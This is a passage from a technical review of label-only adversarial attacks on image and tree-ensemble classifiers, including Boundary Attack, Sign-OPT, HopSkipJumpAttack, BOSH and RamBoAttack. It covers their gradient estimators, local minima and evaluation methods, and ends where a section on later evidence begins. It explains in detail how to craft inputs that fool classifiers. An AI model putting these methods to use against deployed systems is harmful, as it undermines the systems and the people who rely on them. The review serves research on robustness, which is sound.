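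Attackers commonly estimate a gradient from labels in two ways. One is to measure the distance to the boundary in a given direction and estimate the gradient of that distance, which usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The other is to take small steps from a point on the boundary, where about half of all such steps change the label, and use the returned labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Both methods came after an attack that used no gradient.

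### A random walk along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack. The attack starts from a misclassified image and takes a random step that keeps its distance from the original image the same. If the result is still misclassified, the attack moves slightly towards the original and checks again. It discards any step after which the image is no longer misclassified.

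The attack sets its step length by counting how many random sideways steps stay on the misclassified side. If the boundary were flat, about half would. If far fewer do, the boundary is curved at that scale and the attack shortens its steps. If half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the size of its move towards the original in a similar way, and stops when that move has shrunk to almost nothing.

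On ImageNet the final distortions were comparable to those of white-box attacks, but the walk was slow. Against a ResNet-50 it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, took about 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this query count to the discarded steps. A step that lands on the wrong side of the boundary contains information about where the boundary lies, but the Boundary Attack uses it only to tune its step lengths.

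### Turning a direction into a distance

In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), Cheng, Le and colleagues search over directions instead of images. Their attack, OPT, gives each direction $\theta$ a number, the distance from the original image $x_0$ to the first misclassified image along it:

$$r(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : C\!\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \ne y\right\}.$$

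The attacker finds $r(\theta)$ by binary search. Given one correctly classified and one misclassified point on the same line, a query halfway between them halves the interval that contains the boundary. With these distances in hand, the attacker can use the same kind of estimate as with scores:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{r(\theta+\mu u_k) - r(\theta)}{\mu}\,u_k .$$

OPT uses 20 directions per estimate and a trial step $\mu$ of 0.005. The classifier's own score doesn't have to be smooth. Cheng and colleagues also attacked a set of decision trees, whose output is a step function, and reached an average distortion of 0.55 on handwritten digits after about 32,000 queries. However, the distance to the boundary is only "usually" continuous. If a line just grazes a bump in the boundary, turning the line slightly can make it miss the bump, and the distance jumps.

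Binary search also introduces output noise. It stops when the interval is shorter than a tolerance $e$ and returns the misclassified end, so it overestimates the distance by up to $e$. The difference between two distances can then be wrong by up to $e$, and the slope by up to $e/\mu$. With a tolerance of 0.001 and OPT's trial step, the error in the slope can reach 0.2.

How much this matters depends on how close the search is to a minimum. Suppose the boundary is flat, the shortest distance to it is $h$, and $\theta$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the shortest route. Then $r = h/\cos\alpha$, and the steepest slope of $r$ is $r\tan\alpha$. When $r = 4$ and $\alpha = 1^\circ$, the slope is only 0.07, so an error of 0.2 could easily reverse its sign.

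As with rounded scores, repeating the same queries doesn't reduce the error, but here the attacker can reduce it with a few more queries per distance. Starting from an interval of 0.04, six queries reach a tolerance of 0.001 and twelve reach 0.00001, which cuts the largest error in the slope from 0.2 to 0.002. In the convergence proof by Cheng and colleagues, reducing the slope to a tenth requires a trial step ten times smaller and a tolerance a thousand times finer. That takes about ten extra queries per distance, while the bound on the number of steps grows a hundredfold. A lack of steps should therefore limit OPT well before this kind of noise does.

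### One query per direction

Each distance in OPT still takes tens of queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that a single query can tell whether a new direction is better or worse than the current one. The attacker goes out along the new direction to the old distance $r(\theta)$ and asks for the label there. If the image is misclassified, the boundary is closer in this direction. If it is still correct, the boundary is farther away. The estimate keeps only the sign of each comparison:

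$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \operatorname{sign}\big(r(\theta+\mu u_k) - r(\theta)\big)\,u_k .$$

Throwing away the size of the change costs surprisingly little. If $r$ is linear near $\theta$ and $a$ is the entry of $u$ along the true gradient, each direction now contributes $|a|$ along the gradient instead of a multiple of $a^2$. The average of $|a|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and the scatter along every other axis has variance 1. The cosine similarity is therefore

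$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{q - 1 + \pi d/2}} ,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient of $r$. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, this is about 80% of the cosine from full slopes, and 57% more directions make up the difference. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates. If each distance takes 20 queries, then 200 queries buy OPT ten directions and a cosine of about 0.008. The same 200 queries buy Sign-OPT 200 directions and a cosine of about 0.029.

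The experimental results support this. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, Sign-OPT reached an average distortion of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries it reached 1.21, lower than the white-box attack's 1.51.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to get more information from the same signs by solving for the shortest vector that agrees with all of them. This performed about as well as the simple average, probably because a few hundred random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the two methods give similar estimates.

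Binary-search tolerance still matters because the attacker needs $r(\theta)$ for the comparisons. If the stored distance is slightly too long, some slightly worse directions will look better. Once the real differences are smaller than the tolerance, nearly every direction looks like an improvement and the average is close to a random vector. However, only one distance per estimate needs to be precise, so Sign-OPT can use a very fine tolerance without many extra queries.

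Sampling error seems to have slowed Sign-OPT without changing where it stopped. Cheng and colleagues report that the number of directions per estimate had no effect on the distortion the attack converged to, although small numbers delayed convergence. Their theory allows for a worse outcome, because it bounds the average remaining slope by a term that shrinks with more steps plus a term of order $d/\sqrt q$ that doesn't. The experiment is evidence that the second term is far too high in practice. But it compares median distortions, which could hide a minority of images on which the attack got stuck.

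### Standing on the boundary

HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, estimates the normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary) rather than the slope of the distance. Let $S(x)$ be the margin with its sign reversed, so that it is positive for misclassified images and zero on the boundary. We now write $g$ for the gradient of $S$, which points along the normal. The attacker sees only the sign of $S$, written $s(x)$, which is +1 or −1.

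Each round begins with a binary search along the straight line from the current image to the original, which brings the image very close to the boundary. Next, the attack adds random changes $\mu u_k$, where each $u_k$ has length 1, and averages the directions according to their labels:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} s(x+\mu u_k)\,u_k .$$

Directions that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others count negatively, so every returned label contributes to the estimate. Finally, the attack steps along $\hat g$, away from the boundary. In round $t$, it first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by $\sqrt t$, then halves the step until the new image is misclassified. The number of directions starts at 100 and grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$.

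Stepping away from the boundary and then back towards the original image can shorten the distance between the adversarial image and the original. If the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the horizontal line at height 3, an image at (4, 3) starts at a distance of 5. A step of 5 straight up takes it to (4, 8). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), a distance of 3.35 from the original. The two steps have moved the image along the boundary towards (0, 3), the point closest to the original.

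Chen and colleagues compared median distortions at equal numbers of queries. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet with 1,000 queries, the median was 9.75 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 36.86 for the Boundary Attack and 33.60 for OPT. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the medians were 10.95, 40.92 and 53.78, in the same order.

### How far the average can be off

Even an average over infinitely many labels may not point exactly along the normal, because the boundary can curve within the reach of the trial step. Chen and colleagues prove that, at a point exactly on the boundary,

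$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\mu^2d^2}{8\|g\|^2},$$

where $L$ again limits how fast the gradient of $S$ can change. A trial step changes $S$ by $\mu\, g\cdot u$ plus a curvature term of at most $L\mu^2/2$. The label can therefore give the wrong sign only if $|g \cdot u|$ is below $L\mu/2$, that is, for directions that run almost along the boundary.

In a space with many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient $g$. The slope along a random direction of length 1 is typically only $\|g\|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the dimension. The share of unreliable directions, where the label can give the wrong sign for the slope, is therefore of order $L\mu\sqrt d/\|g\|$, where $\mu$ is the trial step and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. The useful part of the average is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the error relative to it can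 be of order $L\mu d/\|g\|$. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient falls by roughly the square of this relative error. Doubling the trial step or the dimension, or halving the gradient, quadruples the possible loss.

Chen and colleagues therefore set $\mu$ to the current distance $D$ divided by $d$. The dimension then cancels, and the bound becomes $1 - \tfrac{9}{8}(LD/\|g\|)^2$. The cosine is at least 0.989 when $LD/\|g\|$ is 0.1, and at least 0.72 when it is 0.5. When it is 1, the bound is −0.125, which no longer rules out an average that points the wrong way.

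The bound covers only bias. For a limited number of directions, the Sign-OPT formula applies here too, because both methods sum random directions with weights of +1 and −1. With 100 directions on a 224 × 224 image, the cosine is about 0.02 even on a perfectly flat boundary. The bound also concerns $g$, the gradient of the classifier's margin rather than of the distance. It weakens where the scores barely change across the boundary, which need not happen at a local minimum of the distortion.

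### Why the attack subtracts a baseline

The trial step can't be arbitrarily small, because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If the image is still a distance $h$ inside the misclassified region, a trial step crosses the boundary only when it moves more than $h$ toward it, and a typical step moves only $\mu/\sqrt d$ in that direction. The attack therefore stops its binary search within a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of the distance, so that $h$ is at most about $\mu/\sqrt d$. This takes about 26 queries for a 224 × 224 image.

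Most labels are then +1, and the estimate includes a large contribution from random directions that have nothing to do with the boundary. Chen and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average label $\bar s$, called a baseline:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big(s(x+\mu u_k) - \bar s\big)\,u_k .$$

Suppose 98 of 100 trial images stay misclassified, so the average label is 0.96. Subtracting that average from each label gives those 98 directions a weight of 0.04 and the two that crossed the decision boundary a weight of −1.96. The estimate then depends mostly on those two directions. If all 100 labels agree, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing about the gradient's direction.

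The benefit is easy to calculate for a flat boundary. The table shows the cosine for 1,000 directions on a 224 × 224 image.

| Distance from the boundary, in typical movements | Trial images that cross | Cosine without baseline | Cosine with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.039 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.009 | 0.029 |

Chen and colleagues checked this on a network for small colour images, whose true gradient they could compute. Their recommended trial step gave a higher average cosine than steps 10 or 100 times larger or smaller. The baseline improved the estimate further, especially when the step was badly chosen.

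### When the distance has a local minimum

A label-only attack searches along the decision boundary for the point closest to the original input, so the shape of the boundary determines where the search can get trapped. The distance to the original is stationary wherever the line to it meets the boundary at a right angle. At such a point, even the exact normal does not help HopSkipJumpAttack, because the attack steps out along the normal and then returns towards the original along the same line.

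Whether the point is a minimum depends on how the boundary bends. Put the original at (0, 0) and the boundary point directly above it at height $D$. If the height of the boundary at a small sideways distance $z$ is $D - \kappa z^2/2$, the squared distance to the original is approximately

$$D^2 + (1-\kappa D)\,z^2 .$$

The point is a local minimum if $\kappa D$ is less than 1. This is always true if the boundary is flat or if the misclassified region bulges towards the original, which makes $\kappa$ negative. The condition fails only if the boundary wraps around the original more tightly than a circle of radius $D$. With more dimensions, it must hold in every direction along the boundary. If it holds in some directions but not others, the point is a saddle.

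Every bulge in the boundary can therefore create its own local minimum, however smooth the classifier is. An example is the margin $S = w - 3 - \cos 2z$, where $z$ is the horizontal position, $w$ is the height, and the original is at (0, 0). The boundary is a wave, and the gradient of $S$ is never shorter than 1. To the right of the original, the distance from the original to the boundary has a local minimum of 2.49 at $z = 1.40$ and another of 4.88 at $z = 4.20$. Between them the distance rises to 5.15. An attack that starts from (5, 4) and takes small, exact steps ends at 4.88, almost twice the best distance. It gets stuck there even though the gradient of $S$ has a length of about 2.

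Real boundaries can have several minima too. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different places, at similar distances from the original image. Chen and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks may end in a bad local minimum because they start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

But an attack can also slow down without a local minimum, and here HopSkipJumpAttack differs from the score-based attacks. On a flat boundary, let $\alpha$ be the angle between the normal and the line to the original, and let $c$ be the cosine between the estimated and the true normal. For each unit of a small step, the image moves $c\tan\alpha$ towards the closest point and about one unit in a random direction along the boundary. With $c = 0.02$, the useful movement is 0.57 at an angle of 88 degrees, 0.02 at 45 degrees and 0.002 at 6 degrees.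 In the earlier example from (4, 3), an exact normal allowed a step of 5, but with $c = 0.02$ any step longer than about 0.21 increases the distance.

Sampling error shrinks along with the slope in the score-based case, but not here. The attack estimates the boundary's normal, while the slope it needs is the small remaining angle between that normal and the line to the original. Noise therefore does more harm near a minimum, whether that minimum is the best one or a poor one. Sign-OPT avoids this problem if its comparisons are accurate and its trial steps are short enough, because it measures the slope of the distance directly.

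This may explain a result in Cheng and colleagues' *Sign-OPT*. In their tests, HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and in some cases reached a smaller distortion. They attribute the difference to HopSkipJumpAttack's higher variance, because it uses one function value per direction while Sign-OPT compares two. That explanation is doubtful for a point on the boundary, where the margin is known to be zero, so each label already shows whether the perturbation raised or lowered it.

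### Newer boundary estimators

Most newer attacks keep the label-weighted average and change how they use it. For an untargeted attack, several of them assume the boundary is flat, an idea that *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) traces to the GeoDA attack. On a flat boundary, the distance to the original has only one minimum, at the point where a line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Because of this right angle, the point lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to any other boundary point in the same plane.

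*CGBA* (2023) describes an attack that searches along such a semicircle, in the plane containing the original, the current boundary point and the estimated normal. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current image is, so a bad estimate can't increase the distortion, but it can make the gain tiny. With 100 directions on a flat boundary and a 224 × 224 image, one search shortens the distance by about 14% at an angle of 88 degrees, but by only 0.01% at 45 degrees, where the distortion is still 41% above the minimum.

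For boundaries with high curvature, the same team developed a second version, CGBA-H. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) also identifies a strongly curved boundary as the one bad case for its method, which moves along a tangent line, and it changes the shape of the search to handle it.

Another approach is to reduce the number of dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The attack randomly changes that list, observes the labels of the resulting images and averages the changes as before. With 500 numbers instead of 150,528 pixels, 100 queries would give a cosine of about 0.34 on a flat boundary. However, the attack can find only changes that the generator can produce, so the smallest distortion it can find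 may be larger than in a search over all pixels.

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the boundary method to attackers who can see scores. It searches along the same semicircle as CGBA, but in an untargeted attack it weights each direction by the margin $S(x + \mu u)$ instead of by its sign. Because the margin is zero on the boundary, one query gives both the size and the sign of the slope along $u$. On a flat boundary this raises the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients by only about 25%, since the sign already carries most of the information. The attack also uses scores to find a better first boundary point, by following estimated gradients from the original image instead of starting from an arbitrary point.

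Reza and colleagues compared their attack with Square Attack, a random search that also uses scores, on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In targeted attacks with a distortion limit of 2, their attack succeeded on 23.4% of images after 10,000 queries and 69.9% after 40,000, compared with 8.1% and 29.6% for Square Attack. In untargeted attacks with a limit of 4 and only 1,000 queries, the two performed about equally well, at 74.9% and 75.2%. Their attack also restricts its trial changes to smooth, low-frequency patterns, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the better estimate at the boundary.

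## The view that attacks get trapped in local minima and misled near them

A label-only attack that makes small moves along the decision boundary should end at whichever local minimum its starting image leads to. Xiao et al. and Vo et al. each designed an attack to fix this problem, and both attacks find smaller distortions than the ones they build on. This improvement is their main evidence that local minima trap earlier attacks, but the new attacks may do better for other reasons.

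### Different starts, different endings

Xiao and colleagues attacked one image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from about 400 random starts. Sign-OPT, which uses labels to estimate the slope of the distance to the boundary, ended at distortions between 1.36 and 1.55. The white-box Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack ended between 1.41 and 1.47. Sign-OPT ended between 0.5 and 1.5 against gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

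If the attack's final results on the neural network were spread evenly over their range, one run would give about 1.46 on average and the best of 30 runs about 1.37. The same calculation for the tree model gives 1.0 and 0.53, so an evaluator who ran the attack once would think the tree model almost twice as robust as an evaluator who ran it 30 times would.

Tree ensembles are likely to have local minima. Each tree compares single pixels with fixed thresholds, which cuts the space of images into boxes, and any misclassified box that sticks out towards the original image can have its own nearest point. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) also attributes local minima to a "rugged decision boundary". An exact solver can find the smallest possible distortion for trees, so we can measure how much larger an attack's distortion is, though the solver took 375 seconds per image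 on one digit classifier. A faster attack designed for trees ended at 2.07 times that minimum, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The label-only attacks in the same study took longer than this attack and ended at larger distortions.

The evidence for neural networks is less direct. Xiao and colleagues plotted the boundary of a digit classifier in a plane through the end points of two runs. The plot shows two separate minima, but they chose the plane to guarantee this. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so a point that looks like a minimum in one plane may still have a descent direction outside it.

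A wide spread of final results doesn't prove that there are many minima either, because two runs from different starts also use different random directions and could stall at different distances from the same minimum. Repeating a run from the same start with new random directions could distinguish these cases. If the basin determines the outcome, the final results should agree.

The narrower spread of the C&W attack does not settle the matter either, because that attack differs from label-only attacks in two ways. It can leave the boundary, whereas they move along it, and it has exact gradients. Xiao and colleagues attribute the narrower spread to the first difference. Some of Sign-OPT's runs also reached 1.36, lower than any C&W run, so estimated gradients can lead to a better result than exact ones.

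### Searching from a pool of starts

A simple remedy is to run the attack many times and keep the best result. BOSH, from Xiao and colleagues, does this more efficiently by abandoning poor runs early and choosing new starting points near good ones. The name refers to Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next trial, and successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst half of the candidates.

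BOSH starts with a pool of random directions, for example 30, and improves each with a label-only attack such as Sign-OPT. After a set interval, it compares the distances to the boundary and drops the worst directions. It then adds new ones and continues with a longer interval.

To choose the new directions, BOSH keeps a record of every direction it has visited, including those it dropped. It splits the record into the best 20% and the remaining 80% and fits a probability density to each group. Then it draws 100 candidates from the density of the best group and keeps the one whose density under that group is highest relative to its density under the other. Drawing a candidate this way amounts to picking a direction that did well and perturbing it at random.

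The results on 100 MNIST images, with Sign-OPT as the base attack, were as follows.

| Method | Starting directions | Average distortion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1 | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT, best of several runs | 30 | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT, best of several runs | 100 | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Halving only | 30 | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| BOSH | 30 | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 829,865 |

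Halving uses almost 80% fewer queries than 30 full runs and gives almost as good a result, so a direction that looks poor early on seldom turns out best. Resampling accounts for the drop from 0.99 to 0.91. Xiao and colleagues observed that the best final direction usually came from resampling rather than the original pool.

This suggests that good minima lie near other good minima, since otherwise new starts near past successes would do no better than random ones. But disturbing a good direction would also help a run that had stalled before reaching a minimum, so the gain from resampling is evidence of a better solution nearby and not necessarily of a trap.

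The improvement was larger on tree models. When built on the older OPT attack, the method lowered the average distortion from 0.952 to 0.722 on a tree model for digits, and from 0.169 to 0.103 on one for particle-physics data. On an ImageNet network, it lowered Sign-OPT's average distortion from 1.43 to 1.18.

BOSH also improved the C&W attack, which uses exact gradients, from 0.96 to 0.91 on MNIST, the same value BOSH reached with Sign-OPT. So a single run can miss better solutions even without estimation error. But a single Sign-OPT run fell short of the 0.91 value by about three times as much as a single C&W run, and estimation error may explain part of that difference.

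### Hard cases

Vo and colleagues claim that attacks that estimate gradients get trapped in local minima, where extra queries don't help. They also claim that the estimates grow noisy as the gradient shrinks, near a minimum or on a plateau, and that the attacks' success depends heavily on the starting image.

To find out how often attacks fail, the team used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each of the 10,000 test images towards each of the nine other classes, starting from the best image in a small pool. With 50,000 queries for each of the 90,000 pairs of image and target class, a full test of one attack can take 4.5 billion queries. The main count used a distortion of 0.9 as the threshold for a hard case, while half of all pairs in a balanced sample ended below about 0.27.

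Hard cases were concentrated in certain combinations of classes. For example, the car that the attacks struggled to turn into a dog was easy to turn into a bird. *RamBoAttack Against Deep Neural Network* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) shows a similar contrast on ImageNet, where a white stork was easy to turn into a digital watch but hard to turn into a goldfish.

Earlier papers reported medians, as Chen and colleagues did for HopSkipJumpAttack, and could easily miss such failures because a median doesn't change when the worst tenth of the results gets much worse. Vo and colleagues therefore also reported means, on a balanced sample of 900 CIFAR-10 pairs. RamBoAttack is their own method, and the version used here begins with HopSkipJumpAttack.

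| Attack | Mean, 25,000 queries | Mean, 50,000 queries | Median, 25,000 queries | Median, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.507 | 0.460 | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.526 | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| RamBoAttack | 0.336 | 0.300 | 0.283 | 0.260 |

At 50,000 queries the medians are nearly equal, but the mean for HopSkipJumpAttack is 0.16 higher than for RamBoAttack. This gap would arise if one pair in ten ended 1.6 higher with HopSkipJumpAttack and the rest ended the same. So most attacks work about equally well on a typical pair, and the dispute about local minima is about a small share of pairs with very bad results.

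The same figures show that some of those pairs were still improving. Between 25,000 and 50,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean fell by 0.106 while its median fell by only 0.019, so most of the improvement came from pairs far above the median. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack's median fell from 10.87 to 4.87 over the same interval. The attack may well improve further with more queries, so some of the ImageNet hard cases (120 pairs still at 15 or above after 50,000 queries) could be unfinished runs.

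### Moving small blocks towards the original

RamBoAttack has three stages. It runs an ordinary gradient-estimating attack until progress slows, switches to BlockDescent, which doesn't estimate gradients, and finishes with another gradient-estimating attack. On CIFAR-10, it switches from HopSkipJumpAttack to BlockDescent when 500 queries reduce the distortion by less than 0.01.

BlockDescent then works as follows.

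1. It compares the current image with the original, pixel by pixel, and sets a step size $\delta$. On CIFAR-10 this is the largest difference in any coordinate, on ImageNet the median difference.
2. It picks a random position and colour channel, and takes the 3 × 3 block of pixels around it. On ImageNet it picks 16 blocks at once.
3. It changes every pixel in the block by $\delta$ towards its value in the original.
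4. If the new image isn't closer to the original overall, it drops the change without spending a query. This can happen because a pixel that differs by less than $\delta$ moves past its target.
5. Otherwise it submits the image and keeps the change only if the classifier still returns the target class.
6. After a pass over all the coordinates, it divides $\delta$ by 1.2 (by 2 on ImageNet) and starts again.
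7. It stops when the average reduction in distortion over recent queries becomes too small.

Vo and colleagues chose small blocks because image classifiers mostly use small filters that respond to local patterns. An attack that changes the whole image tends to leave traces of the starting picture everywhere. BlockDescent can keep the starting picture's features in regions that matter to the classifier and restore the original image elsewhere. In hard cases, the remaining changes were concentrated in regions that a separate visualisation tool marked as important for the target class.

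BlockDescent can also get stuck where gradient descent would not. Suppose the classifier returns the target class as long as the changes to two pixels add up to at least 1, and the current changes are 0.3 and 0.7. Reducing either one alone loses the target class. Changing both pixels by 0.5 would keep the target class and lower the distortion from 0.76 to 0.71, but that requires moving one pixel further from its original value. The final stage of RamBoAttack can increase one change while reducing the other.

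In the count over all CIFAR-10 pairs, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, about a fifth as many at 0.8, and half as many at 0.7. This means RamBoAttack turns many very bad results into moderately bad ones. For example, if Sign-OPT leaves 1,000 pairs above 0.9, and so at least 1,000 above 0.7, then RamBoAttack leaves about 100 above 0.9 but at least 500 above 0.7. At least 400 of its pairs therefore end between 0.7 and 0.9, still far above the typical 0.26.

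The advantage also depends on the task. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. Xiao and colleagues lowered the average distortion of untargeted Sign-OPT from 0.14 to 0.10 on a network of the same design by using many starting points. If both results hold generally, BlockDescent helps with the large failures of targeted attacks but does not achieve the smaller gains possible with new starting points.

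### A trap in two dimensions

To show the cause of these failures, Vo and colleagues used the toy classifier from the first section, which has only two inputs. Its decision boundary is the curve $z_2 = h(z_1)$, with $h(z) = (z-2)(z-1)^2(z+1)^3$. Points above the curve belong to the target class. The source point, which is the original input, lies below the curve, and the attacker wants the closest point to it in the target class. They ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point with different random seeds. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point, and HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5% of runs. RamBoAttack always came at least close to it.

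If the source is at (1, −4), each of the curve's two valleys contains a local minimum of the distance to the source. The better one is at (1.72, −2.92), 1.30 from the source, and the worse one is at (0.14, −2.04), 2.14 away. The boundary between them rises to (1, 0), 4 from the source. An attacker who starts at (0, 1) and heads for the source meets the boundary in the left valley, and small exact steps then lead to the worse minimum. An attacker who starts at (2, 1) meets the boundary in the right valley and ends at the better one.

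BlockDescent can get from one valley to the other. With the CIFAR-10 settings and one coordinate in place of a block, its first step from (0.14, −2.04) has length 1.96, the larger of the two coordinate differences from the source. Moving down by 1.96 leaves the target class, and moving right by 1.96 increases the distance. The first reduction shortens the step to 1.63. A move to the right then lands at (1.77, −2.04), above the right valley, where the distance is 2.11. This is just below the starting distance of 2.14, so BlockDescent keeps the move. Four reductions later, a downward step of 0.79 brings the distance to 1.40, and the last stage can finish the descent.

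BlockDescent escapes here by taking a long step. It doesn't measure any slope during the step, so better gradient information doesn't explain the escape.

Vo and colleagues nevertheless write that the estimated gradient in the toy example "appears to be noisy" and sends the attacks the wrong way along the boundary. There are good reasons to doubt that noise is the cause. With 100 directions on a flat boundary, the formula from the previous section gives a cosine of 0.99 in two dimensions, compared with 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates. Sampling error, the main problem for images, is therefore almost absent in the toy example. The team also notes that a different starting point can lead all the attacks to the best solution. Changing the starting point moves the search to another basin without changing the estimator, so it should not help so easily if a noisy estimator were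 the cause.

Curvature could still produce a large error in the gradient estimate. HopSkipJumpAttack's usual trial step is tiny for an image, but in two dimensions it's half the current distance. At the minimum with distance 2.14, the trial step would be 1.07, long enough to reach past the top of the hump. If the toy runs used this setting, the labels reflected the boundary across both valleys, not the slope at the current point. Correcting that error would take a shorter trial step rather than more samples, but following accurate local slopes leads to the nearest minimum.

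The 2.5% success rate raises another problem for the claim that noise is to blame. Every run began at the same point and differed only in its random seed, so chance must have decided which runs succeeded. Random errors made 97.5% of the runs fail only if exact gradients lead to the better minimum. If exact gradients lead to the worse one, the errors are instead why 2.5% succeeded. A run with exact gradients from the same starting point would have settled this, but the team compared only attacks that use estimates or random steps.

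The toy example is therefore strong evidence that a boundary can trap a local search. It provides only weak evidence about the effect of noise, and little about how common such traps are for images, where a search that can't go left or right still has thousands of other directions to try.

### Does noise increase near the minimum?

The claim that noisy gradient estimates mislead attacks near local minima needs separate evidence from the claim that attacks get trapped there. Vo and colleagues infer the effect of noise from the way attacks stop in hard cases. They don't compare estimated with true gradients in those cases, although they had the network and could have done so.

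Their results allow an indirect test. For the reasons given in the previous section, sampling error near a minimum harms HopSkipJumpAttack more than it harms Sign-OPT. If noise near minima is the main problem, HopSkipJumpAttack should do much worse than Sign-OPT.

HopSkipJumpAttack does somewhat worse than Sign-OPT. On the balanced CIFAR-10 sample, its mean distortion was lower at 25,000 queries but higher at 50,000. Vo and colleagues also found Sign-OPT better at refining a solution and used it for the last stage of both versions of RamBoAttack. But the two attacks differed by only 0.04 at 50,000 queries, while even Sign-OPT ended 0.12 above RamBoAttack. An error that affects mostly HopSkipJumpAttack can't explain a gap that both attacks share. Local minima could explain it. Slow progress across a plateau could too, because a long BlockDescent step would also cross a plateau.

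### Did the choice of test pairs decide the result?

Much of the published comparison uses pairs on which the rival attacks had already failed. For CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues collected 400 pairs that were hard for the Boundary Attack and another 400 that were hard for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. They then showed that RamBoAttack did better on these pairs.

Such a comparison favours the new attack. If an attack failed on 5% of its runs purely by chance, whatever the images, its hard set would consist entirely of unlucky runs. The same attack with new random numbers would solve 95% of them, and so would any other attack with the same failure rate.

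Vo and colleagues have two replies. One is the count over all 90,000 pairs, with no selection, in which RamBoAttack still had far fewer failures. This answers the objection for CIFAR-10, but no comparable count exists for ImageNet, where the team thought testing all 1,000 classes would take too much computation.

The other reply comes from a set of 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack itself. On this set, RamBoAttack still had lower mean and median distortion than the older attacks, and it succeeded more often at both 25,000 and 50,000 queries. If selection explained all of its advantage, the older attacks should have won here.

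This test is less independent than it seems, because RamBoAttack begins by running one of its rivals. BlockDescent, the next stage, never accepts a change that increases the distortion. A pair that ends above 0.9 was therefore almost certainly above 0.9 when the first stage ended, so the set consists largely of pairs on which a gradient-estimating attack had already done badly. The test does show that the rivals don't do especially well on the pairs where RamBoAttack fails, but the full count is better evidence.

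### How much depends on the starting image

For 100 pairs from each of the two CIFAR-10 hard sets, Vo and colleagues reran the attacks from ten other starting images. The older attacks' final distortions varied widely with the starting image, while RamBoAttack's were lower and varied less. On pairs that weren't hard, the starting image made little difference for any attack.

We would expect this if different starts lead into different basins. But the best start can depend on the attack. For one picture of a car, one dog image gave the best result with the Boundary Attack, while a different dog image worked better with both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack. The boundary and its minima are the same for all three attacks, so the outcome also depended on the route, which random errors partly determine. This is only one picture, but the larger test has the same problem, because the measured spread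 combines the effect of the starting image with that of the random directions in each run.

An attacker can't tell in advance which starting point is good, and trying several takes extra queries and makes detection more likely. Vo and colleagues therefore want an attack that works from any starting point. Others have tried to find better starting points. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* criticises existing attacks for focusing on the search and neglecting the initial direction, which it chooses using prior information. Yuan and colleagues take their initial direction from images of the target class because directions that reach that class may be rare.

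Attacks on text classifiers can also depend on their starting point. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes earlier label-only methods that begin with a randomly altered, already misclassified text and then make it more similar to the original. That initial text limits how often they succeed and how good their results are. LimeAttack instead begins with the original, estimates which words most affect the classifier's decision and changes those first.

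### Later evidence and a rival explanation

Vo and colleagues released their code and test images, but by October 2026 no independent group appears to have published a replication of the 90,000-pair count or a direct rebuttal. Later papers are relevant to parts of the argument.

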